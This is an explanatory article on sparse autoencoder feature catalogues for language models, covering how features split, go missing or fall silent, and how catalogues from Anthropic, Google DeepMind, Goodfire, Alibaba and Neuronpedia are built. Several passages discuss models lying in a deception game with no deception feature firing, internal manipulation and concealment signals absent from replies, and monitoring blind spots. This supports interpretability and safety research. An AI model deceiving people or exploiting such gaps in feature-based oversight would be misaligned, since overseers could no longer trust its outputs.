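# Feature catalogues, audits and steering products when features are not canonical

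## What feature catalogues are and why their entries are not canonical

A feature catalogue is a published or hosted collection of named features for one language model. Each entry pairs a recurring pattern in the model's internal activity with a short label, such as "Arabic script" or "deception and betrayal", and usually includes the passages of text on which the pattern is strongest. Researchers find the patterns with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild the model's activity from a few active units in a large set. People or other language models then write the labels.

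Four organisations do much of this work. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an early, influential study of SAEs and now applies them to its own models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as more than 400 trained SAEs for the open Gemma 2 models. Goodfire, a startup, has offered labelled features of Meta's Llama models through a programming interface. Neuronpedia is a public website that hosts SAEs from many groups and gives each unit its own page.

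Researchers use feature labels to design experiments and interpret the results. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) selected Goodfire features for Llama 3.3 70B whose labels concerned deception and roleplay, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". They turned each feature down or up and then asked the model whether it was subjectively conscious. Nearly every answer was yes with the features turned down, and few were with them turned up. The experiment shows that some directions inside the model affect some of its answers. The stronger conclusion, that the model affirms consciousness more often when its machinery for deception is turned down, would be a remarkable finding, but it requires the labels to be right and to cover everything the features do.

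In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) had models play a party game of hidden roles in which lying was the easiest way to win. In Llama 3.3 70B, they set a feature with the same label, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", to its lowest and then its highest value, and the model lied about its role both times. In Gemma Scope, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies. The samples were small, and the researchers call the results preliminary. The steering tool itself worked, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them. DeLeeuw and colleagues leave open whether the labels were inaccurate or the SAE had never isolated a unit for strategic lying. A missing unit would be the more serious problem, because better labels could not fix it.

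Developers also rely on such features. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists SAE features among the practical tools of its alignment assessment. Two months later, TechRadar reported, the company described internal signals of "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" in Claude Mythos Preview that did not always appear in the model's replies.

### From activations to latents

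A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it has a list of numbers for each token, called activations. In a transformer, the standard design, every layer reads from and adds to a running vector for each token, known as the residual stream. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are usually trained on this vector, which has 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied model.

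The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. Only a few concepts are present on any one token, so the overlap does limited harm. An SAE is meant to recover the separate concepts.

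It has two halves. The encoder takes an activation vector $x$ and computes how active each unit should be. The decoder adds the active units back together to give an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are matrices of trained weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$ are constant offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets most entries to zero. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each unit of the SAE is called a latent. It consists of a row of the encoder, which determines when the latent activates, and a column of the decoder, which determines the direction it adds to the output. The full set of latents is called the dictionary.

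Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, give the basic training loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the total activity of all the latents multiplied by $\lambda$, so training pushes most latents to zero on most tokens.

The trainer therefore controls both the width, which is the number of latents in the dictionary, and L0, which is the average number of latents active on one token. A larger $\lambda$ gives a lower L0 and a worse reconstruction. Some designs drop the penalty and fix L0 directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps the $k$ most active latents on each token and zeroes the rest. Width is typically much larger than L0. One GPT-2 dictionary discussed below has 98,304 latents, of which about 44 are active at a time.

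The training loss rewards accurate reconstruction from few active units and has no term for concepts. It is reasonable to hope that these units will correspond to the concepts a model works with, but the loss does not guarantee it.

### The hope for one correct list

In feature splitting, a latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several more specific latents in a larger one. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents on a one-layer transformer. In the 512-latent dictionary, one latent fired on base64, a scheme for writing binary data as text. The 4,096-latent dictionary had three base64 latents: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for base64 that decodes to ordinary text. The 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

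*Towards Monosemanticity* conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries cover roughly the same ground with less specific features. On this view, a small dictionary summarises a large one, and the choice of size matters little.

Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and looked for each feature's closest match there. The median correlation between a feature's activity and its match's was 0.72, against 0.46 for the best-matching neurons. Patterns that recur in separately trained models are unlikely to be accidents of one SAE run. But the team took no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description. They also found that features sometimes merged as well as split when they moved from a small dictionary to a larger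 one, so the refinement did not form a tree.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to test whether large SAEs converge on the true features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no variant lists), complete (it leaves out no feature needed to explain the model) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). If large SAEs do converge this way, their latents should meet all three conditions.

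### Six latents or nine

Their toy example shows why we should not expect convergence. Suppose a network represents coloured shapes, with three colours (red, green, blue) and three shapes (circle, square, triangle). It stores each of these six properties as a vector of length 1, at right angles to the other five.

A dictionary of six latents can assign one to each property. To reconstruct a blue square, it activates "blue" and "square", each at strength 1. The reconstruction is perfect, L0 is 2, and the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$.

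A dictionary of nine latents can instead assign one latent to each combination, so a blue square activates only the "blue square" latent. The sum of the two original directions has length $\sqrt{2}$, and decoder directions normally have length 1, so this latent fires at about 1.41. The reconstruction is again perfect, L0 is 1, and the penalty is $1.41\lambda$. The penalty is lower than before for every input, so an SAE with room for nine latents gets a lower loss from the nine combinations than from the six properties, even though the network was built from the six properties.

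This is composition, and it gets worse as the dictionary grows. Ten colours and ten shapes make 20 properties but 100 combinations, so only a wide dictionary has room to list the combinations. Here, extra width takes the dictionary further from the true features, although on the magnification view it should bring it closer. The nine-latent dictionary has no entry for "blue" alone. It has three accurate entries that each combine blue with a shape, so a user who steers with one of them will get a shape as well.

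Karvonen and colleagues point out that, at the extreme, an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in principle reconstruct everything perfectly and explain nothing. The loss alone can also cause splitting. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues that used 100-dimensional artificial data with exactly two underlying features. Across a wide range of penalty strengths, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined loss than the best two-latent dictionary. So when a latent splits in a wider dictionary, the split may reflect a distinction that the model makes, or it may just be a way to cover the same data with a lower loss.

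### What larger dictionaries add

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, each twice as wide as the last, from 768 to 98,304 latents. Their L0 ranged from 35 to 44. To check that the results were not peculiar to GPT-2, they added two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

In their first method, SAE stitching, the researchers add a latent from a large dictionary to a small one and measure the reconstruction error again. They can do this because an SAE's output is a sum of contributions from its latents. If the error falls, the latent carried information that the small dictionary lacked, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the small dictionary already contained that information and the stitched SAE now represents it twice. They call this kind of latent a reconstruction latent, and it should replace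 the overlapping latents in the small dictionary rather than be added to them.

Testing every combination would take far too long, so the latents were sorted by cosine similarity instead, which is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles. A latent counted as novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every decoder direction in the smaller dictionary. For the Gemma SAEs, the threshold was 0.4.

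The two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries have 768 and 1,536 latents, and 657 of the latents in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller. Adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where it fires, the smaller dictionary's error rises twice as much as the larger one's. This suggests that the smaller dictionary lacked the feature, rather than covering it with a broader latent. There is no sign that the largest dictionary was complete either, since the final doubling, to 98,304 latents, still cut the error from 1.21 to 1.14.

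If incompleteness were the only problem, one could still hope to find canonical features by training larger SAEs. But some reconstruction latents in the larger dictionaries closely matched *several* latents in the smaller one, as composition would produce. The second method therefore tests whether a large dictionary's latents can be decomposed.

A meta-SAE is an SAE trained on the decoder directions of another SAE. Leask and colleagues trained one on the 49,152 directions of a large GPT-2 dictionary. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

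To check that the meta-latents were meaningful, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick out the latent from five candidates. It picked correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest equivalent from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. An "Einstein" entry in a large catalogue is therefore roughly a combination of entries from a small one.

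The meta-SAE accounts for 55.47% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the bundles miss nearly half of what distinguishes the latents. Shi and colleagues add that the cut at 0.7 divides a continuous range of similarities, and that the meta-SAE was fitted to the decoder's weights and not tested on the model's activations or behaviour. The experiment leaves open whether GPT-2 itself treats Einstein as one thing or six, but it does undermine the assumption that a single entry in a large dictionary must be an indivisible concept. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two models and no very large SAEs, and they advise trying several widths and choosing one to suit the task.

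### Same data, different seed

These results all compare dictionaries of different sizes. Fixing a width by convention might at least give the same list every time. As a control, Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size and found good agreement, with 94% of latents having a close counterpart.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the starting weights. They used the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal pairing, to match each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other, because latents come in no particular order. They counted a latent as shared if matching on the encoder and matching on the decoder gave it the same partner and both similarities were at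 least 0.7.

SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. If a publisher retrained such an SAE with a new seed, about 92,000 of its catalogue's entries would not reappear. On Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, SAEs with about 33,000 latents shared 42%. Comparing more runs finds matches for more latents, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a given SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

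The unshared latents were harder to describe on average, but many were intelligible. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its firing well. The closest latent in the other run fired on odd characters inside longer words. A catalogue built from that run would have had no entry for the abbreviated country names, and readers could not have told from the catalogue that it was missing.

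The 94% and 30% figures differ because the GPT-2 SAEs in the control were small and used ReLU with the penalty shown above, while the Llama SAEs were large and used TopK. Paulo and Belrose varied these choices and found that agreement falls as dictionaries widen, is higher for ReLU SAEs than for TopK ones, and rises with longer training. The matching procedure made little difference. No single percentage therefore holds for SAEs in general, but the catalogues in use come from wide SAEs, which tends to lower agreement. Goodfire's SAEs for Llama have 65,000 latents, and some in Gemma Scope have a million.

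Checking agreement within Gemma Scope can be misleading. Google DeepMind's team told Paulo and Belrose that it had started every SAE in the collection from the same seed, so some of the resemblance between those SAEs may come from the shared seed.

Work from 2026 qualifies this somewhat. Shi and colleagues report that Gerasimov and colleagues estimated, for each latent, the probability that a similar one reappears in a new training run. The stable latents carried most of the information relevant to reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had weak individual effects and tended to fire on rare surface forms, but together they occupied regions of activation space that did recur across runs. If that holds generally, separate SAEs find much the same regions but divide them into latents differently, which still matters to anyone who reads a catalogue one entry at a time.

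### Latents that fall silent

Composition and seed dependence affect which latents exist, while feature absorption affects whether a sensibly labelled latent fires when it should. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) discovered absorption in *A is for Absorption* using a spelling task, which has the advantage that the right answer is always known.

One Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B has a latent that seems to mean "starts with S". It detects this well, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of cases caught, and 1 is perfect). It fires on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". The model can still spell "short" because another latent, for the word itself, has a direction that includes a small component of "starts with S". This second latent fires about five times as strongly as the first normally would, which compensates for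 the component's small size. When the researchers switched the second latent off, the model's preference for the correct letter dropped sharply. When they first removed the "starts with S" component from its direction, switching it off had almost no effect.

The cause is again the sparsity penalty. If five of 100 S-words are "short", an SAE with separate latents for "starts with S" and "short" needs 100 activations for the first and five for the second, 105 in all. If the "short" latent also encodes the first letter, the "starts with S" latent can stay off for those five words, and the total falls to 100 with the same reconstruction. Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss in a simple setting of this kind, and they reproduced it in an artificial dataset with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred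 only alongside another, the latent for the broader feature stopped firing exactly where the latent for the narrower one fired.

Ordinary splitting can be harmless by comparison. In a different Gemma Scope SAE, "starts with L" splits into one latent for capital L and another for lowercase l, and anyone can find both and add them up. Absorption leaves a latent that appears to cover the whole feature but has exceptions no one would guess from its label or top examples.

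To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues take the words whose first letter a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on labelled examples) identifies correctly. They count the cases in which all the main latents for that letter are inactive and one other latent, pointing partly in the probe's direction, clearly supplies the first-letter information instead. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, and Shi and colleagues put the average rates in that study at up to about 0.35. The rates rise as SAEs get wider and sparser. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) reports the same trend in new SAEs, averaged over all 26 letters.

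Chanin and colleagues think their absorption rates are too low, because they leave out cases where several latents share the absorbed information. Shi and colleagues object that the thresholds were set by hand, with no estimate of false positives, and that the trained-model tests cover only first letters. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has since extended the test to families of concepts. A rate can also be low because the SAE has no unit for the concept, which leaves nothing to absorb. This happened in some of the sparser ReLU SAEs in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, where the main latents for a letter fired on as little as 9% of its words and no other latent took over the rest.

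Choosing a narrow dictionary does not solve the problem either, because an SAE with too few latents tends to merge concepts that often occur together, an error known as hedging. Redesigned SAEs are less prone to absorption, notably the Matryoshka type, which nests small dictionaries inside large ones.

The same mechanism could affect more important concepts than spelling, because it needs only a broad concept and a narrower one that implies it. Insider trading that involves lying is a kind of deception, for example, so an SAE with a latent for securities fraud could leave its "deception" latent inactive on exactly those cases. No one has shown that this happened in the experiments of DeLeeuw and colleagues, but the results would look the same if it had.

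### Real without being the only correct unit

Latents can be real even if catalogue entries are not canonical. The best evidence is still a latent for Arabic script that Bricken and colleagues studied in detail. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, and holding the latent at a high value after a string of digits changed the continuation in the way its label would suggest. So the latent tracks something in the text, and the model uses the direction it writes.

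The same latent also missed all five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, in a random sample of text. A different latent fired on those, and still others covered parts of the script. A dictionary with a different width or seed might well divide Arabic differently from this 4,096-latent one, and both could pass the same tests. Paulo and Belrose therefore recommend treating an SAE's features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of what the model actually uses.

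Claims made from a catalogue differ in how much they assume. "This latent fires on Arabic script, and removing it hurts predictions of Arabic" is about one latent, and an experiment can settle it whatever other dictionaries contain. "This is the model's Arabic feature" assumes that the list is unique. "The model combines these two concepts and no others" assumes that the entries are atomic. "No deception feature fired, so the model was not deceiving anyone" assumes that the list is complete and that every latent fires whenever its label applies, which is the least supported of these assumptions.

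## Building and publishing a feature catalogue

A developer largely determines how detailed a catalogue will be before anyone writes a label. The developer first chooses a model, a layer, a body of text, and the SAE's width and sparsity. They then train the SAE, collect the passages on which each latent fires most strongly, attach labels, and decide what to release. A concept can drop out at any of these steps, and someone who searches the finished catalogue for it usually cannot tell where it dropped out.

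### Choosing a layer

Most SAEs read a single layer of a single model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) built Anthropic's catalogue for Claude 3 Sonnet, the company's medium-sized commercial model at the time. They trained their SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract concepts. Goodfire used layer 19 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 50 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

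A catalogue of one layer misses whatever the model computes in other layers. On some prompts, Templeton and colleagues found features for the input and the output but none for the steps in between, and they suspected that the model computed those steps before or after the middle layer they studied. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that some features changed the model's output reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. Goodfire guesses that the model spreads some concepts over several layers, so an SAE at layer 19 captures only part of the direction.

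Users tend to adopt the developer's choice of layer. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) studied layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B because, according to the paper, no other layer of that model had a public SAE, although Neuronpedia had offered features from seven of the model's layers since late 2025.

### Choosing the text

The developer makes the SAE's training data by running text through the model, recording the activations for every token and shuffling them. The SAE can only learn patterns that occur in that text. Templeton and colleagues used text similar to Claude's pretraining data, with no conversations in the format Claude uses as an assistant. Goodfire used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations between people and chatbots.

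Goodfire had also tried web text, which produced interesting features that worked less well in a chat product. Its researchers think this is because many features that shape a reply fire on the special tokens that mark conversation turns, which web text lacks. A mixture of web and chat text gave more varied features, but more of them almost never fired, and they seemed less suitable for steering. With a fixed amount of text, more variety means fewer examples of each concept. Much of this is Goodfire's qualitative impression, though Google DeepMind later ran a more controlled test.

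The original Gemma Scope included SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2. DeepMind had trained them on the chat model's activations, but only on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without the model's own replies. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suspected that these SAEs had missed concepts specific to chat. They tried adding real replies to the training text, and also fine-tuning the existing SAEs by briefly training them further on replies.

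Their test concept was harmful intent, meaning the user is asking for something harmful. They collected harmful and harmless requests and added jailbreaks, wordings meant to get round a model's safety training, to some of the harmful ones. Then they looked for the one latent in each SAE that best separated the two groups. The best latent in the fine-tuned SAEs separated them clearly better than the best latent in the originals. It made little difference whether the replies were included from the start or only during fine-tuning.

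Changing only the text, with the same model, brought harmful intent closer to having its own latent. This result covers one concept, so we can't infer from it how many other entries changed. Even the improved latent did worse than a linear probe. Adding examples of the concept to the fine-tuning text, taken from the test's own training prompts, made no significant difference.

DeepMind has since made fine-tuning on replies its standard method. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) first train each SAE on pretraining text, then fine-tune a copy on prompts from two public chat collections together with Gemma's replies. This saves time and makes the two versions easy to compare. But because the chat SAE starts as a copy, a latent that appears in both is only weak evidence that the model itself kept the feature through chat training.

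### Choosing width and sparsity

Together, width and L0 determine the level of detail more than any other choice. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active per token on average, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

They used training loss as a rough measure of quality and studied how best to divide a computing budget between more latents and longer training. They had no estimate of how many concepts Claude has, so they could not base these widths on one.

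The stated width can also be misleading because some latents are dead, meaning that they never fire. This study counted a latent as dead if it did not fire on a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents in the smallest dictionary were dead, compared with 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The "34 million" dictionary therefore has about 12 million working latents. It is 32 times as wide as the smallest but has only about 11 times as many working latents. Later developers have reduced the problem. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes a large set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, trained with an extra term to discourage dead latents, and reports a negligible number in almost all of the dictionaries.

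Of the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, the smallest has one "San Francisco" latent, the middle one has two, and the largest has eleven. The two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart among the nearby latents in the smallest. Enlarging the dictionary both split existing latents and added new ones, and Leask and colleagues later found the same in GPT-2.

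Less visible settings also affect what a catalogue can contain. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues penalised latents that fire often and eliminated any that fired on more than 10% of tokens. This removes many uninformative entries, but it also means that if a fifth of all tokens share a property, no single latent can fire on all of them.

The best level of detail depends on the use. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that narrower and sparser SAEs were better for steering in Goodfire's experience, while classification probably benefits from broader ones. Google offers four widths for the main layers of Gemma 3, from about 16,000 latents to a million. In the model card, Google generally recommends 64,000 or 256,000, and refers users to Neuronpedia to see what kinds of features appear at each width.

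### Chemical elements in Claude 3 Sonnet

Chemical elements are a good test of what a larger dictionary adds, because the full list is known and some elements come up far more often than others. Templeton and colleagues tested elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. For each concept, they gave Claude a short prompt ending in the concept's name and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

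Elements that the training text mentions often almost always had a latent, and those it mentions rarely or never did not. Larger dictionaries reached further down the list. The pattern was regular enough to give a rule of thumb, which held across all four categories. If $N$ is the number of latents that are not dead, a concept has an even chance of getting its own latent at a frequency slightly below

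$$f \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

Subtracting the dead latents gives an $N$ of about 1.03 million for the smallest dictionary, 2.7 million for the middle one and 12 million for the largest. An element that appears once in five million tokens would therefore probably be missing from the two smaller dictionaries and present in the largest. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

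Claude may have a concept even if no single latent represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A combination of broader latents could represent a rare element in the same way, and a user who searched for the element's name would find nothing.

The elements alone cannot show whether the gaps come from the SAE or from Claude, because the two were trained on very similar text, so an element that was rare for one was rare for the other. London's boroughs show clearly that the catalogue lacked some of Claude's knowledge. Claude could list all the boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary.

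The count also depends on how specific a description must be for the judge to accept that a concept is in the dictionary. Under the study's rules, "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" did not count as a Feynman latent, but the same description with "especially Richard Feynman" barely did.

Templeton and colleagues think it quite likely that they have found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. With their methods, finding the rest across all layers would take much more computing power than training Claude did. Even with that much computing power, users would face a trade-off between rare concepts and broad ones. The extra width that adds a feature for a rare chemical element also splits the San Francisco feature into eleven, and no single width in the study captured both kinds of concept.

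### Collecting examples and attaching labels

Once the SAE is trained, the developer runs text through the model again and records the passages that activate each latent. This text can differ from the training text. Templeton and colleagues took their displayed examples from the public collections The Pile and Common Crawl instead of Anthropic's internal data. Neither collection contains conversations in Claude's assistant format, so the researchers warn that the examples may not clearly show what a chat-related feature does. For example, one latent activates strongly across such conversations and may be important to Claude's persona as an assistant. When the researchers set it to a strongly negative value, Claude answered more like a human. Readers who see only the displayed examples would think the feature is about dialogue in general.

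The amount of text also matters. Neuronpedia used 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens, for its pages on Goodfire's Llama 3.3 70B dictionary. A latent that fires once in a million tokens will have about one example in that sample, which is very little to base a label on.

A language model usually writes the labels after reading the examples. The labels are not part of the SAE, so they are easy to replace. Neuronpedia announced in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* (2025) that it had rewritten many Gemma Scope labels with a new method and written its own labels for Goodfire's 70B dictionary. The latents did not change, so anyone who cites a feature should give its index number and dictionary as well as its label.

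Some catalogue entries are incomplete. *Follow the Features* (2026), which uses SAE features to choose training data for language models, looked up its four most important Gemma Scope 2 features on Neuronpedia. Three had no recorded activations, and one of those also had no label. The fourth, labelled "numbers after quotes", had examples to check the label against. Four features are too few to estimate how common such gaps are.

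### What developers release

The last step can remove concepts that the SAE did learn. McGrath and colleagues report that Goodfire removed about 30% of the features in its Llama 3.1 8B dictionary and 3.5% in the 70B one, or roughly 19,700 and 2,300 of the 65,536 latents in each. These figures include dead latents, so the number removed for harmful content is unknown. The harmful content they were concerned about was mostly graphic description of crime, learned from the chat data. Removing it is a reasonable precaution for a public product, but it leaves gaps where a safety auditor might search. Goodfire invited safety researchers to ask for the full versions.

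Goodfire's download page for the 70B dictionary has the weights and a configuration file but no label file. The model card refers users to Goodfire's API for the labels. In February 2026, the company added a notice to its 2024 post that its SAE demo and API were deprecated. The weights still work without either, but researchers who chose features by Goodfire's labels can no longer rely on the service that supplied them.

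The table compares the main releases. Its scores for whole dictionaries or samples don't show how reliable a particular entry is.

| Release | Layers | Widths | Weights public? | Labels public? | Quality scores public? | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic, May 2024) | Middle layer | 1M, 4M, 34M | No | For features shown in its browser | For samples of features | Templeton and colleagues: probably orders of magnitude short |
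| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind, 2024) | All layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some of 27B | 16k to 1M | Yes | On Neuronpedia | For whole dictionaries | Smith and colleagues: current SAEs are far from a canonical set |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind, December 2025) | All layers of five Gemma 3 sizes | 16k and 256k at every layer, up to 1M at four | Yes | On Neuronpedia, with gaps | For whole dictionaries | McDougall and colleagues: SAEs miss features that wider ones capture |
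| Llama 3.1 8B (Goodfire, 2024–25) | Layer 19 | 65,536 | Yes, after removals | Through Goodfire's API, now deprecated | None on the model card | McGrath and colleagues: SAEs capture a fraction of the model's computation |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Goodfire, 2024–25) | Layer 50 | 65,536 | Yes, after removals | As above, plus Neuronpedia's own labels | None on the model card | As above |
| Qwen-Scope (Alibaba, May 2026) | All layers of seven Qwen models | 32k to 128k | Yes | Feature pages on Neuronpedia for Qwen3.5-2B | Results on applications instead | *Qwen-Scope*: features are a "candidate vocabulary" |

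These developers all acknowledge that their catalogues are incomplete, but they do so in technical papers and posts that someone looking up a single feature may never see.

The releases also differ in how easily users can test whether a feature depends on the dictionary. Gemma Scope 2 makes this easiest. At four layers of each model, it offers SAEs with a range of widths and sparsities, and for one combination of width and sparsity it adds SAEs trained from other random seeds, which the first Gemma Scope lacked.

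Qwen-Scope covers more layers than Goodfire's releases, with 544 separate dictionaries by a count of its layers and settings. But it does not let users compare widths at the same sparsity. For its two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network on each token, it offers a dictionary of 32,000 latents with 50 active at a time and one of 128,000 with 100 active. If a concept has a latent in only one of them, a user cannot tell whether the width or the sparsity is responsible. The five other models have two sparsities but only one width each.

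### Why outsiders cannot recheck a closed catalogue

Anthropic published a browser for its Claude 3 Sonnet features but did not release the weights of the model or the SAEs. Templeton and colleagues cite safety and competition as reasons for this, and for withholding the model's size and the units on some of their graphs. Readers can open a feature, look at the passages that activate it and judge whether the label fits, but they cannot enter their own sentence to see whether it activates the feature.

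Readers who see only the displayed passages can notice when a label doesn't fit them, but not when a latent fails to fire where it should. Chanin and colleagues found that a "starts with S" latent did not fire on the word "short" because they could run a Gemma Scope SAE on any word they liked. Nobody outside Anthropic can run this test on the "secrecy" or "treacherous turns" features in Claude 3 Sonnet.

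The selection of features is another problem. Templeton and colleagues studied four features closely because they were easy to interpret, and say that these four are not representative. They also compared 100 randomly chosen features with 100 neurons and found the features more interpretable on average. Outsiders cannot draw a new sample to check that result, or repeat the steering experiments.

Releasing the SAE alone would not solve this, because outsiders would have no activations to run it on. A service that returned the active latents for any submitted text would let them look for missed cases. They would still need the activations themselves to train a second dictionary and find out whether another width, seed or training text would give the same feature.

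With an open model, researchers can check a feature catalogue against other dictionaries without the original developer's help. *Llama Scope* (2024) provides 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. For the chat version that Goodfire used, Neuronpedia has SAEs for seven layers, including layer 19, where Goodfire trained its own. A researcher can therefore look for a Goodfire feature in a second dictionary for the same layer. Anyone with enough computing power can also look for the latents that Goodfire removed by training a new SAE on the same public conversations. The new SAE would not reproduce Goodfire's list exactly, but it could show whether the model has a direction for a concept missing from the published catalogue.

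## Looking up a concept on Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia is the easiest place to look for a feature in a second dictionary, because its pages all follow one format. Its *Introduction* describes the site as a public database of data from inside models and a set of free tools for testing ideas about those models. The site runs models on its own servers, so users need no special hardware.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer who had founded a privacy startup, created Neuronpedia. Its listed supporters include Decode Research, Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, AISTOF, Manifund and Anthropic. Anthropic therefore helps fund a site where outsiders try several of its own methods. The public can also donate through a Decode page that covers both Neuronpedia and SAELens, a software library for SAEs.

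### From a game to a public database

Lin built the first version of Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It became a role-playing game with pixel art, in which players wrote explanations of neurons and a language model scored them. Lin (2025) reports in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's.

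The game served only one narrow research question. In early 2024 Lin closed it and, with direction from the researcher Joseph Bloom, began hosting SAEs and tools for studying them. In March 2025 Lin released the code and data, so a research group can now run a private copy of the site with its own dictionaries.

Most of Neuronpedia's large additions in 2026 were tools other than SAEs. In May, the site's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced natural language autoencoders, which translate activations into sentences. In July, it announced the Jacobian lens, which shows the concepts a model has "in mind" at each token. The site added interp-engine, the software that now runs all of its live work, in August. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that on large models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes over 40 times as much text per second as the widely used Transformers library.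 This has let the site host larger models. The site also still gets new SAEs, including dictionaries for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 from David Chanin, who led the absorption study.

In October 2026, Neuronpedia's home page listed 40 models and offered search over more than 50 million latents and other vectors, backed by over five terabytes of data. The site also has pages for 8.6 million neurons and more than 36,000 attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens.

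### What a feature page contains

Every latent on the site has an identifier made up of the model, the dictionary and an index number. For example, `gpt2-small@8-res_fs24576-jb:8426` is latent 8426 in one dictionary for GPT-2 Small. The dictionary's name, `8-res_fs24576-jb`, gives the layer (8), the place in the model (the residual stream), the series (feature splitting, with 24,576 latents) and Joseph Bloom's initials.

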